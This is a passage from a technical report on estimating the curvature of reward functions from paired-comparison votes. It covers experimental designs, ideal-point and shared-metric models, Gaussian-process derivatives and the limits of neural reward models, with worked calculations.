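for every available pair. When votes are close to even, the variance of the predicted log-odds is then at most $4m/N$ for every available pair, including those nobody compared. With a D-optimal design, 400 comparisons per coefficient therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on the worst pair as well as on average (own calculation). A pair that violates the inequality is worth adding. Zhu and colleagues arrive at nearly the same advice from their error bound, which is to ask next about the pair whose difference in features past comparisons cover least.

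### Why two levels are not enough

Many experiments only switch attributes on and off, for example by comparing answers with and without a summary, so they can't measure the diagonal of the Hessian. If an attribute has only the values −1 and +1, its square is always 1, and the squared terms cancel in every pair. A straight line and a curve with a sharp peak midway between the two levels then fit the comparisons equally well.

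Attributes with two levels can reveal a mixed derivative only if some pairs of answers differ in exactly one of the two attributes involved. If both attributes switch, their product keeps its sign and cancels from the comparison. Comparing long answers that have many examples with short answers that have few therefore gives no information on whether length and examples reinforce each other. Nyarko and Schwabe (2018), in *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes*, work out how many attributes should differ. When each answer is equally likely to win, the information about two-way interactions is proportional to $D(K-D)$, where $K$ is the number of attributes and $D$ is the number in which the two answers differ. It is greatest when they differ in about half. With ten attributes, pairs that differ in one attribute carry 36% as much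 information as pairs that differ in five, and pairs that differ in all ten carry none. However, pairs that differ in every attribute give the most information about slopes.

Estimating curvature requires at least three levels of a feature. With levels −1, 0 and 1, the half-square column is ½ when an outer level is compared with the middle one. In the equal-weight design for one feature, a standard error of 0.1 on the curvature requires 2,400 evenly split votes. A third of these go to the outer pair, which measures only the slope, so an analyst interested only in curvature could drop that pair and use 1,600 votes (own calculation). D-optimality balances precision across all coefficients, so it is not the best criterion for an analyst who cares about only one of them.

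### An eight-pair design for two features

Two features at three levels each give nine possible answers and 36 pairs, while ten features at three levels give over 1.7 billion pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, Van Berkum's book constructs D-optimal designs for quadratic models in which outcomes range over a sphere or a cube, then reduces the number of pairs. It also tests how well the designs perform when votes are not evenly split. The later paper *Reduction of the number of pairs in paired comparison designs* (1989) continues this work on quadratic models.

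The example below, calculated for this report, is a small design of the same kind. It compares each corner of the three-by-three grid with the midpoints of the two sides that don't touch that corner, and gives all eight pairs the same number of votes. The last column uses the reward from the two-feature example.

| Answer A | Answer B | Row $(u, v, \tfrac12u^2, \tfrac12v^2, uv)$ | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
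| 500 words, 2 examples | 300 words, 1 example | (2, 1, 0, ½, 1) | 27% |
| 500 words, 2 examples | 400 words, 0 examples | (1, 2, ½, 0, 1) | 62% |
| 500 words, 0 examples | 300 words, 1 example | (2, −1, 0, ½, −1) | 5% |
| 500 words, 0 examples | 400 words, 2 examples | (1, −2, ½, 0, −1) | 18% |
| 300 words, 2 examples | 500 words, 1 example | (−2, 1, 0, ½, −1) | 5% |
| 300 words, 2 examples | 400 words, 0 examples | (−1, 2, ½, 0, −1) | 18% |
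| 300 words, 0 examples | 500 words, 1 example | (−2, −1, 0, ½, 1) | 27% |
| 300 words, 0 examples | 400 words, 2 examples | (−1, −2, ½, 0, 1) | 62% |

The columns are mutually orthogonal, so with even votes the errors in the five estimates are uncorrelated. The best possible design on the same nine answers would save less than 2% of the comparisons. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take 160 comparisons for each slope, 400 for the mixed derivative and 3,200 for each of the other two second derivatives. Comparing all 36 pairs equally often would measure the second derivatives just as well but the slopes less well (own calculation).

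The votes in the example are not evenly split, which somewhat reduces precision. With 2,000 comparisons, or 250 for each pair, the standard errors are 0.15 for the second derivative whose true value is −1, 0.20 for the one whose true value is −4, and 0.06 for the mixed derivative, whose true value is 1. If raters instead compared the centre with one step each way along each feature, as in the second-difference method, the standard errors for the two second derivatives would be 0.13 and 0.20, and the votes would contain no information about the mixed derivative (own calculation). The regression therefore also estimates the trade-off between the features at practically the same cost.

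When there are many features, varying them all at once may be unwise, since raters who face too many differences may fall back on shortcuts. Nyarko describes partial profiles, which show only a few features in each comparison. Estimating a mixed derivative requires showing at least two features together.

### Software and signs of failure

Any logistic regression program can fit this model. In R, the command `glm(win ~ 0 + d1 + d2 + q11 + q22 + q12, family = binomial)` fits the two-feature version. The five predictors are the columns of the row above, and the 0 removes the intercept. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes a function, BTm, that takes the features of each item and computes the differences, but it needs squares and products supplied as extra features. The R package AlgDesign can pick D-optimal rows from a list of candidates. Python's scikit-learn applies a default penalty that,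 unless switched off, shrinks every coefficient and flattens the estimated curvature.

The most obvious failure is separation, in which some set of coefficients predicts every vote correctly. Scaling those coefficients up always increases the likelihood, so the estimates grow without bound. The program reports huge coefficients with even larger standard errors, which can be mistaken for a sharp peak. Wide pairs and small samples make separation likely. Even if raters vote at random, $2m$ votes on generic pairs are separable half the time, by Cover's counting theorem, and real votes are easier to separate than random ones. With ten features, it therefore takes at least 130 comparisons before a fit is likely to exist. A penalty gives finite estimates, but the size of the curvature then comes largely from the penalty, so using closer pairs is a better remedy.

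An ill-conditioned information matrix, one whose largest eigenvalue is thousands of times its smallest, has two common causes. The first is a poor choice of origin, which is harmless. Between 300 and 500 words, squared length is almost a linear function of length, and the ratio of the eigenvalues for the three-pair design is about 3,500. Subtracting 400 from each length reduces the ratio to 12 without changing the estimate of $H$ (own calculation). The second is a gap in the data. If every answer has one more example for each extra 200 words, then $v = u/2$ and the three quadratic columns are proportional to one another. The votes then determine only $H_{11} + H_{12} + H_{22}/4$, and no rescaling can separate the terms. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue shows which combination of coefficients the votes leave undetermined, and the analyst can then ask for pairs that vary it.

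A subtler warning is an eigenvalue of $H$ that changes sign when the model is refitted to resampled data. Each resample should draw raters with replacement and keep all of each rater's votes, because votes from the same rater are not independent. With 200 comparisons in the eight-pair design, the flatter eigenvalue, −0.70, has a standard error of about 0.42, so its estimate would be positive in about one sample in twenty, making the fitted peak a saddle (own calculation).

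The problem gets worse with more features, because the extreme eigenvalues of a matrix accumulate errors from all its entries. If the true reward has no curvature, and each entry of a 50-by-50 Hessian has an independent standard error of 0.1, the estimated eigenvalues will still range from about −1.4 to +1.4 (own calculation), and the direction that looks sharpest will be noise. Resampling alone won't reveal this, because each resample starts from the same noisy estimate, so the eigenvalues also need to be compared with those estimated from votes simulated under a purely linear reward.

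These calculations all assume that every rater has the same $g$ and $H$. If raters agree about the curvature but not about the best outcome, the regression needs a separate slope for each rater. The next section covers this case.

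## Learning one shared curvature from people with different ideals

Suppose that half the raters in the running example most like 200-word answers, the other half most like 600-word answers, and reward falls away from both ideals with a curvature of −1. If an analyst pools their votes, a 400-word answer wins 55% of the time against a 300-word or a 500-word answer, which implies a curvature of only −0.43. Comparing lengths 50 words apart instead of 100 brings the estimate to −0.79 but takes many more votes. If the analyst keeps the two groups apart, the second difference is exactly −1 in each (own calculation). Fitting a separate best length for each person therefore lets the analyst recover the shared curvature.

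### The ideal-point model

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed such a model in 1950. Each person has an ideal point $u$, the outcome she likes best, and her reward falls with the squared distance from it:

$$r(x) = -(x-u)^\top M\,(x-u).$$

$M$ is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It sets how much a step in each direction counts, and the resulting distance, $\sqrt{(x-u)^\top M(x-u)}$, is a Mahalanobis distance. The Hessian is $H=-2M$ everywhere, so learning the distance matrix is the same as learning the curvature. In the earlier case of length and worked examples, $u=(4,1)$ and $M$ has 0.5 and 2 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it.

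The reward multiplies two unknowns, $M$ and $u$, which looks awkward for a regression. In a comparison, however, the term $u^\top M u$ cancels:

$$r(a)-r(b) = -\left(a^\top M a - b^\top M b\right) + v^\top(a-b), \qquad v = 2Mu .$$

This is linear in $M$ and $v$. It is the quadratic regression from the last section, with $v$ as the slope at the origin, so an analyst can fit $M$ and $v$ and then compute $u=\tfrac12 M^{-1}v$.

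Take $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and $u=(1,2)$, which gives $v=(4,2)$. Compared with the outcome $(0,0)$, the reward is 2 higher at $(1,0)$ and the same at $(2,0)$. By the formula, $-M_{11}+v_1=2$ and $-4M_{11}+2v_1=0$, so $M_{11}=2$ and $v_1=4$. Similarly, the reward is 1.5 higher at $(0,1)$ and 2 higher at $(0,2)$, so $M_{22}=0.5$ and $v_2=2$. It is 3.5 higher at $(1,1)$, so $M_{12}=0$. The ideal point is then $\big(4/(2\times 2),\; 2/(2\times 0.5)\big) = (1,2)$, which matches $u$.

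A second person has the same $M$. Compared with $(0,0)$, her reward is 2 lower at $(1,0)$ and 0.5 higher at $(0,1)$. These two differences give $v=(0,1)$ and an ideal point of $(0,1)$ (own calculation). She needs to supply only two differences, rather than the five required from the first person, because $M$ is already known.

### When the distance matrix is singular

If $M$ is singular, there is a direction $w$ with $Mw=0$, so the ideal points $u$ and $u+w$ give every outcome the same reward. For example, with $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, people with ideals at $(1,2)$ and $(1,50)$ vote identically. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) proves that the ideal point is identifiable for a given $M$ exactly when $M$ has no zero eigenvalue. The paper adds that the part of $u$ that can't be identified hardly matters for predicting choices, because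 the person doesn't care about it.

A zero eigenvalue of $M$ is a problem for someone who wants to know what the person likes best, and a small one is nearly as bad. If $M_{22}=0.01$, an error of 0.1 in $v_2$ moves the estimated ideal by 5 units (own calculation).

A fit can also return a $v$ with a component along a direction in which $M$ is zero. With $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $v=(4,2)$, reward rises by 2 for every unit of the second feature without limit, so this person has no ideal point. Software that computes $u$ with a pseudoinverse, the usual substitute when no inverse exists, will still return a $u$. Checking whether $2Mu$ equals $v$ detects this (own inference).

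The published methods also force the eigenvalues of $M$ to be zero or positive, since a distance can't be negative. The fitted surface is therefore never a saddle, whatever people prefer, and where reward curves upwards the fit typically shows no curvature. Getting evidence of a peak requires refitting without this constraint and checking the signs of the eigenvalues.

### Learning one person's matrix and ideal

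Xu and Davenport seem to have been the first to estimate $M$ and $u$ together from comparisons. They assume that the features of all items are known, that one person answers, and that she always picks the item closer to her ideal.

The main idea is to separate what $v$ can explain from what only $M$ can explain. Let $R$ be the matrix with one row $x_i-x_j$ for each compared pair, $\delta$ the vector of differences in squared distance from the ideal, and $q_M$ the vector with entries $x_i^\top M x_i - x_j^\top M x_j$. Since $\delta = q_M - Rv$, projecting out everything that lies in the range of $R$ removes $v$ and leaves

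$$(I-RR^\dagger)(\delta-q_M)=0,$$

where $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$. The condition is linear in $M$ and $\delta$. The algorithm then has three steps.

1. Choose $M$ and the squared distances of all items from the ideal so that they agree with the votes as well as possible. A vote incurs a penalty unless the winner is closer by a fixed margin. Smaller penalties discourage large values and departures from the linear condition. This is a convex problem, so the solver can't get stuck in a local optimum.
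2. Compute $u$ from $M$ and the distances by regularised least squares.
3. If desired, hold $u$ fixed, estimate $M$ again, and repeat until $u$ settles.

Because the votes are error-free, they determine $M$ only up to a positive factor, which agrees with the earlier result for quadratic rewards. When two eigenvalues of $M$ are nearly equal, their eigenvectors are hard to tell apart.

In simulations with 100 random items and 2, 5 or 10 features, the errors in both $M$ and $u$ fell rapidly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. With two features, the method estimated ideals and rankings more accurately than two methods that assume ordinary Euclidean distance, and it did only slightly worse when Euclidean distance was correct. With five features, the third step cut the error in $u$ by up to nearly 60% between 40 and 200 comparisons, but made little difference outside that range. Five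 features give 20 unknowns, for which the planning rule for noisy votes gives 8,000 comparisons (own calculation). The rule and the simulations measure different errors, but most of the gap arises because the simulations assume that the person never makes a mistake.

Xu and Davenport also applied the method to doctoral admissions at Georgia Tech. They took 33 applicants who won fellowships, 33 who were admitted without one and 34 who were rejected, and derived 3,333 comparisons by assuming the department preferred the groups in that order. The fitted ideal applicant had a grade average of 4.06 on a scale that ends at 4.0, but only 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative entrance test and 4.68 out of 6 on the writing test. They say the real ideal should be the maximum on every feature and point to criteria missing from the data, since large groups of rejected applicants had higher test scores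 than some fellowship winners.

An ideal-point model always has a peak, so when features are omitted, someone estimating curvature may find a peak where nobody's reward has one. This can happen even when the model predicts well. In a second dataset of 88 ranked applicants, fewer than 20% of the possible comparisons were enough to identify over 90% of the top 22.

### Sharing the matrix across people

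One person's matrix $M$ has $D=d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, so learning it from her answers alone takes on the order of $d^2$ comparisons. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes instead that $K$ people have different ideals but judge distance by the same $M$. The total number of unknowns is then $D+dK$, so each additional person adds only $d$.

They start with an idealised case in which people report exact differences in squared distance. Three conditions are necessary:

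- the group must supply at least $D+dK$ measurements, or $d+D/K$ per person on average;
- each person must supply at least $d$, because nobody else's answers say anything about her ideal;
- there must be at least $D+d+1$ different items.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Each item has a row containing its features, their squares and their pairwise products, and each comparison contributes the difference between two items' rows. With $n$ items, at most $n-1$ of these differences are linearly independent. Twenty features give 230 columns (20 features, 20 squares and 190 products), so the data must include at least 231 items, however many people take part.

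Meeting these minimums does not guarantee recovery, and Canal and colleagues give a counterexample. They also construct sets of pairs that allow recovery with the minimum number of measurements and items, if the items' features come from a continuous distribution. For a single person, randomly chosen pairs work with high probability once the numbers of items and comparisons are a constant multiple of $D+d$. They conjecture that random pairs work for groups too.

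The table shows how much sharing one curvature saves with 20 features and 100 people. The last row uses the earlier rule of 400 votes per coefficient (own calculation).

| | Own matrix for each person | One shared matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 23,000 | 2,210 |
| Exact differences per person | 230 | about 22 |
| Noisy votes per person | 92,000 | 8,840 |

Sharing the curvature cuts the number of votes needed by a factor of ten, but nearly 9,000 per person is still far more than most people will give. Of the 2,210 unknowns, 2,000 describe ideals. An analyst who wants only the curvature can accept poor estimates of the ideals, and then needs about 840 votes per person to estimate the contribution of $M$ to the same accuracy (own calculation).

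For noisy votes, Canal and colleagues minimise a convex loss over $M$ and the vectors $v_k$, one for each person, with limits on their size. Treating $v_k$ as a free unknown, rather than as $2Mu_k$, is what makes the problem convex. If $N$ is the total number of votes, they prove that the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2+dK}{N}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A fixed accuracy therefore takes of order $d+d^2/K$ votes per person, which is of order $d$ once there are at least about as many people as features. If the reward curves in only $s$ directions, this falls to order $s$. Their proof of that result needs at least of order $d^2$ people, though they believe that of order $d$ would do.

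They prove a separate guarantee for recovering $M$, since a model can predict votes well without recovering it. If the votes follow a known link function, the squared error in $M$ and in the $v_k$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The constant depends on how well the items' features and squares can be told apart, and they leave open how it grows with $d$. Standard theory for correctly specified regressions gives a rate of $1/N$ when each person votes many times, so the error probably shrinks faster than the bound guarantees.

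If each person casts $m$ votes, so that $N=mK$, the prediction bound becomes $\sqrt{d^2/(mK)+d/m}$. Adding people shrinks only the first term, which reflects the error in estimating the shared matrix. Reducing the second term requires more votes from each person.

### When each person answers only a few questions

A language model's embedding can have thousands of coordinates, and no one will answer thousands of questions. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove that, in general, $M$ cannot be recovered from even a very large crowd if nobody answers enough questions to locate their own ideal. If each person makes at most $d$ comparisons among items in general position, every possible $M$ fits all the answers, even with infinitely many people who report exactly how much they prefer one item to another.

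In the running example, suppose a person reports that a 300-word answer is 1.5 units better than a 400-word one. If the curvature has size 1, her ideal length is 200 words. If it has size 3, her ideal is 300 words (own calculation). For any curvature, exactly one ideal length fits her report, so the report can't be used to test the curvature. Adding more people who give one report each doesn't help, because each also adds an unknown ideal.

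The theorem allows people's ideals to depend on which questions they received, so it does not rule out learning a shared curvature when questions are assigned at random. Suppose the average ideal is 200 words, the curvature has size 1, and an analyst asks randomly chosen people one question each. One group compares 300 words with 400 and prefers 300 by 1.5 on average. The other compares 400 with 500 and prefers 400 by 2.5 on average. A curvature of size 3 would also fit, but only if the average ideal were 300 words in the first group and 367 in the second, which random assignment rules out in a large sample. Average reports from random groups therefore identify a shared curvature (own inference). This works when people state how much they prefer one length to another, but averaging votes flattens the curve, as in the example that opened this section, unless the two lengths in each pair are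 very close.

One question beyond the limit removes the difficulty. Each person compares a 400-word answer with a 300-word one and also with a 500-word one. Under a logistic link, the number of people who choose 400 words both times, divided by the number who never choose it, tends to $e^{\kappa h^2}$, where $\kappa$ is the size of the curvature and $h$ is the spacing. People's ideals cancel out of this ratio. Among 1,000 raters, half with ideals at 200 words and half at 600, about 169 would choose 400 words twice and 62 would never choose it. The logarithm of 169/62 is 1.0, which matches the true $\kappa h^2$ in this example. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,200 such raters (own calculation).

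Fitting $M$ and everyone's ideal jointly to the same votes by maximum likelihood would give a curvature of −2, twice the true value, no matter how many people took part (own calculation). With so few votes per person, the estimated ideals overfit chance results, and the fit then exaggerates the curvature. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem. It shrinks as each person casts more votes.

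Wang and colleagues use structure in the items to recover $M$ when there are many features. Suppose that many items lie in a subspace of only $s$ dimensions, such as a family of answers that differ in just a few respects. They prove that even if a person's ideal lies outside the subspace, some point inside it would lead to the same comparisons among those items. The problem within the subspace therefore has only $s$ features, and $s+1$ exact measurements per person are enough to recover the part of $M$ that applies there, if at least $s(s+1)/2$ people take part. All of $M$ can be recovered if each subspace contains a rich enough set of items and the subspaces together point in enough different directions.

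The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each subspace, with orthonormal basis $B$, use the method of Canal and colleagues to estimate the small matrix $Q=B^\top M B$, which measures distance inside it.
2. Find the symmetric matrix whose restrictions $B^\top M B$ come closest to all the estimates, by least squares.
3. Replace that matrix with the nearest one that has no negative eigenvalues.

When the subspaces are one-dimensional, this is the earlier method of combining second differences along several directions, and ten features again need at least 55 lines.

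The error bound for the combined matrix has one term for random error in the small matrices and another for systematic error, both divided by a number that measures how evenly the subspaces cover all directions. Wang and colleagues warn that the systematic term can dominate and suggest a standard bias correction when people answer few questions. Given the doubling in the example above, this correction seems worth using.

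Wang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated votes. With ten features and 80 lines, the error in $M$ fell as they added people or votes per person, and they report good recovery from as few as two votes each. Robust regression worked better than least squares in the second step. Recovery still worked when items lay slightly off the lines, but got worse as they moved further away. The researchers leave finding such subspaces in real embeddings to future work. An analyst who can edit the outcomes doesn't have to find them, since she can show each person several versions of one answer that differ along a single line.

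### Testing whether people share a matrix

These savings depend on people sharing the same curvature even though their ideals differ. Canal and colleagues test this on an existing dataset in which 48 people compared every pair of 37 colours, in both orders. Each colour has three coordinates, for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, on a scale designed so that equal distances look equally different. A learned common matrix, which weighted lightness most heavily, predicted held-out choices much better than distance on the original scale, so colour differences that look equal do not affect liking equally.

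A common matrix also predicted slightly better than individual ones when each person supplied fewer than about 20 pairs, but the individual matrices did better with many more pairs. Canal and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a matrix for only three features takes few votes to estimate. But if everyone had the same matrix, estimating 48 separate ones would not improve predictions, however many votes there were. The result therefore looks like evidence that the common matrix is only an approximation, though the failure may be mild (own inference). An individual matrix can also absorb a person's sensitivity, so people whose curvatures have the same shape but who vote with different consistency would produce the same pattern.

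To separate these explanations, an analyst can fit three models: one matrix $M$ for everybody, $M$ multiplied by a separate scale $\beta_k$ for each person, and a free matrix for each person. If the separate scales account for most of the improvement on held-out votes, people share the ratios and signs of the curvature, which is usually what matters. A likelihood-ratio test can compare the common matrix with the free ones. For the colour data, free matrices add $6\times47=282$ parameters. If the common matrix is right and each person votes many times, twice the gain in log-likelihood should be around 282, give or take about 24 (own calculation). The test is unreliable when each person votes only a few times, and it is then better to fit one matrix to each of two large groups and compare them.

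The assumption of a shared curvature may also fail because people's curvatures vary with their ideals. Suppose that everyone judges length by its logarithm, so that doubling an answer's length matters equally at any length. Measured in words, the curvature at the ideal will then be four times as large for people who like 200 words as for people who like 400 (own calculation). Splitting raters by preferred length would reveal this, and replacing length with its logarithm would restore a common curvature matrix.

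If no such change of features is obvious, the matrix can vary across the space. *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries* (2024) covers the space with $N$ reference points and learns a separate matrix near each one. With $p$ features and a relative error of $\omega$, this takes on the order of $N^2\log N + Np^2\log(p/\omega)$ questions. In each question, respondents judge which of two items is more similar to a third, so the answers measure perceived similarity, which can differ from preference, as it does in the colour data.

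*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) learns the change of features itself. A neural network shared by all users maps prompts and answers into a new space, where reward falls with ordinary squared distance from each user's ideal. Curvature in the original features varies from place to place, because it depends on the network's derivatives (own inference). Every ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes, so a new user has to supply only enough votes to set her weights. However, the model can't represent anyone whose ideal lies outside the region that the prototypes span. On a dataset of summaries and another of generated images, small PAL networks matched the accuracy of much larger reward models. Chen, Rege and colleagues also found that datasets collected under rigid rubrics suppress differences between people, which would make a common matrix look better than it is.

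### Distance to an ideal in hyperbolic space

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ideal point but change the geometry. Their reward is $-\tfrac12$ times the squared distance between an outcome's features $\phi$ and a learned point $\theta$, measured in hyperbolic space. This is a space of constant negative curvature, in which volume grows exponentially with distance. If $-1/R^2$ is the curvature of the space, the distance is

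$$R\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(\frac{\theta_0\phi_0-\theta\cdot\phi}{R^2}\right), \qquad \theta_0=\sqrt{R^2+|\theta|^2},\quad \phi_0=\sqrt{R^2+|\phi|^2}.$$

The method learns from demonstrations rather than preferences. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would explain what someone does, assuming that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Rusu and colleagues choose the curvature of the space in advance as a hyperparameter, compare a few values such as −1 and −4, and leave learning it to future work.

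The curvature of the space is not the curvature of the reward, but it does affect it. At the ideal, the reward's Hessian is

$$-\left(I-\frac{\theta\theta^\top}{R^2+|\theta|^2}\right).$$

With $\theta=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and a space of curvature −4, both diagonal entries are −0.67 and the mixed derivative is 0.33. In flat space they would be −1 and 0 (own calculation). A single vector $\theta$ therefore determines both what the person likes best and how all the features interact. This model needs far fewer parameters than the ideal-point model with a free $M$, but it cannot represent some combinations of ideal and interaction that the ideal-point model can.

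On Objectworld, a standard test in which an agent moves around a grid of coloured objects, the hyperbolic rewards led to better policies than a linear reward, a flat-space distance and a neural network. They remained better as the grid became more crowded, and a curvature of −4 worked best. Rusu and colleagues also modelled visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The hyperbolic model with a curvature of −4 again predicted most accurately, and it used 15 parameters while the neural network used 1,601. They tested on only four of the 26 paths, so the ranking of models could easily change with more visitors.

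Their most interesting claim for this topic concerns mixed derivatives, which measure how strongly the distances to two exhibits interact in the fitted reward. For all 78 pairs of exhibits, they compared this interaction with the tendency of visitors who came close to one exhibit to come close to the other. The correlation was 0.52 at a curvature of −4 (p = 0.0026 after allowing for the overlap between pairs), and it barely changed when they controlled for the distance between exhibits. The linear and flat-space rewards showed no such correlation because neither allows features to interact, whereas the hyperbolic reward necessarily has some interaction between any two features on which $\theta$ is not zero. The correlation also uses paths that the model had already fitted. It suggests that the interactions reflect real behaviour, but a fairer test would compare them with a flat-space model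 that has a free $M$, on new visitors.

The distance formula doesn't require demonstrations, and the same reward could be used in a Bradley-Terry model. But the log-odds would no longer be linear in the unknowns, so the convex fits and sample guarantees for a shared $M$ would not carry over (own inference).

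## Reading curvature off Gaussian-process and neural reward models

Quadratic and ideal-point models assume a formula for the reward, and the fitted coefficients give the Hessian. When no formula is credible, an analyst can fit a flexible function to the comparisons and differentiate it twice. Common choices are Gaussian processes, which suit a handful of features, and neural networks, which developers use for text and images. The analyst can compute a curvature from either fit at any point, even where the comparisons contain almost no information about it.

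### Curvature from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any votes, the analyst assumes that the rewards of any finite set of outcomes are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance given by a kernel $k$. A common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the typical size of a reward and the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which rewards stay similar. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, list the attractions of this approach. It doesn't require a linear reward or a neural network, it adjusts its complexity to the data, and it estimates its own uncertainty.

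A vote is a yes or a no, so the posterior (the distribution of reward functions given the votes) is not Gaussian. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) use the Laplace approximation to approximate it with a Gaussian.

1. Find the rewards $\hat f$ of the compared outcomes that maximise the log-likelihood of the votes plus the log of the prior.
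2. Compute $W$, the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood with respect to those rewards.
3. Treat the posterior as Gaussian with mean $\hat f$ and covariance $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where $K$ is the prior covariance matrix of the compared outcomes.

Votes depend only on differences, so they also fix the reward of one arbitrary outcome at zero and adjust the kernel to match.

Differentiation is linear, so the derivatives of a Gaussian process are Gaussian too. With one feature, the posterior mean of the second derivative is

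$$\hat r''(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \frac{\partial^2 k(x,x_i)}{\partial x^2}, \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}\hat f .$$

Let $V(x,x')$ be the posterior covariance of the rewards at $x$ and $x'$. *Equivalence of Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions and Bayes Estimators for Functions* (2020) obtains the posterior variance of the reward's second derivative by differentiating $V$ twice in $x$ and twice in $x'$, then setting $x'=x$. Setting $x'=x$ first and differentiating the variance $V(x,x)$ gives a different answer. For example, far from all data $V(x,x)$ is constant, so its derivatives are zero, but the reward's second derivative has a standard deviation of $\sqrt3\,\tau/\ell^2$ there (own calculation).

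The kernel must be smooth enough for this to work. *Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modeling derivatives* (2022) requires $2k$ derivatives of the kernel for the $k$-th derivative of the function, so curvature needs four. Among the popular Matérn kernels, the 5/2 version has just enough and the 3/2 version has too few. With several features, the entries of the Hessian are jointly Gaussian, so an analyst can draw a thousand Hessians from the posterior. The fraction with only negative eigenvalues estimates the probability of a peak (own inference).

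There are two open Python implementations. Benavoli and Azzimonti wrote the prefGP library to accompany their tutorial. It covers nine models of preference and choice, including one for people who can't tell close options apart. Bıyık and colleagues published the code for their method of choosing questions.

### Choosing questions for a Gaussian process

Each vote supplies at most one bit of information, so Bıyık and colleagues pick the pair whose answer should reveal most about the reward. They score a pair by taking the uncertainty about the answer under the current posterior and subtracting the average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. Pairs score high when the model can't predict the winner but a person would find the choice easy, so comparing an outcome with itself scores zero.

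They tested this on a robot that learned a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. Each of ten people privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9, then compared pairs of shots that differed in speed and angle. After 15 chosen comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out answers. A linear reward with its own chosen comparisons and a Gaussian process with random ones each predicted 62%. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process with chosen comparisons, 5.1 for the one with random comparisons and 3.4 for the linear reward. The linear reward did badly largely because its best shot always lies at an extreme of speed or angle, so it can't represent a favourite target in the middle.

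Fifteen comparisons were enough to predict better than a linear model, while the planning rule for a quadratic in two features is 2,000 comparisons. However, the study measured predictions rather than derivatives, and its test set had only five questions per person.

An analyst who wants curvature can change the objective. Let $c$ be the posterior covariance between $r''(x)$ and the difference $r(a)-r(b)$, and let $v$ be the variance of that difference. Under a logistic link, one vote on $a$ against $b$ lowers the variance of $r''(x)$ by about

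$$\frac{c^2}{v + 1/\big(p(1-p)\big)},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that $a$ wins (own calculation). The best next question is the pair that makes this largest. The cost of computing a Gaussian process limits all such methods to few features, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the length scale decides the answer

Suppose unlimited votes in the running example have revealed the exact rewards at three lengths: −2 at 200 words, 0 at 400 and −2 at 600. The true curvature at 400 words is −1. The table shows the results of fitting a Gaussian process to these rewards with different length scales (own calculation). The process uses the kernel above with $\tau=3$, and the reward at 400 words is fixed at zero.

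| Length scale in words | Estimated curvature at 400 words | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.09 | 17 |
| 100 | −2.2 | 3.5 |
| 200 | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| 400 | −1.1 | 0.02 |

All four fits pass through the three known rewards, so the differences between them come entirely from the prior. The error bars also depend on the prior. At a length scale of 50 words, the error bar is so wide that the estimate is uninformative, while at 400 words the estimate is off by 0.13 with an error bar of only 0.02.

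The problem is worse outside the range of the data, because the fitted reward returns towards the prior mean. With a length scale of 100 words, the estimated curvature at 600 words is +2.3, and the predicted reward for an 800-word answer is −0.28, while the true reward is −8 (own calculation). An optimiser using this fit would score such an answer nearly as high as the best one.

Software usually picks the length scale $\ell$ by maximising the probability of the votes. This works only if raters have compared outcomes that are closer together than the length scales being considered. One simple safeguard is to report the curvature under several length scales. Another is to model the reward as a quadratic plus a Gaussian process for the remainder, so that the fit reverts to the quadratic rather than to a constant where data are sparse (own inference).

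### Why accurate rankings do not give accurate curvature

Developers judge a neural reward model mainly by how often it ranks two answers correctly. A network could learn the running example almost perfectly and still get its curvature wrong. Suppose its error is $0.01\sin(x/0.05)$, a ripple that repeats every 31 words and never exceeds 0.01. Differentiating the error twice divides its amplitude by $0.05^2$, so the second derivative is off by up to 4. The fitted curvature then swings between −5 and +3, while the true value is −1 everywhere.

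The ripple has almost no effect on rankings. It can reverse a pair only if the true rewards differ by less than 0.02, as they do for 1.7% of random pairs of lengths between 100 and 700 words. On those pairs, raters split no more unevenly than 50.5% to 49.5%. Detecting the ripple at three standard errors from random pairs would take at least 360,000 votes, even if the analyst knew its period and phase (own calculation).

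Improving ranking accuracy can distort the reward's shape. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) replaced a known reward with evenly spaced scores in the same order. Networks trained on votes generated from these scores ranked items more accurately, especially with few votes, because fewer items were nearly tied. But applying the same change to a grid of lengths from 100 to 400 words would turn diminishing returns into a straight line (own inference).

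### Measuring a neural network's curvature over a distance

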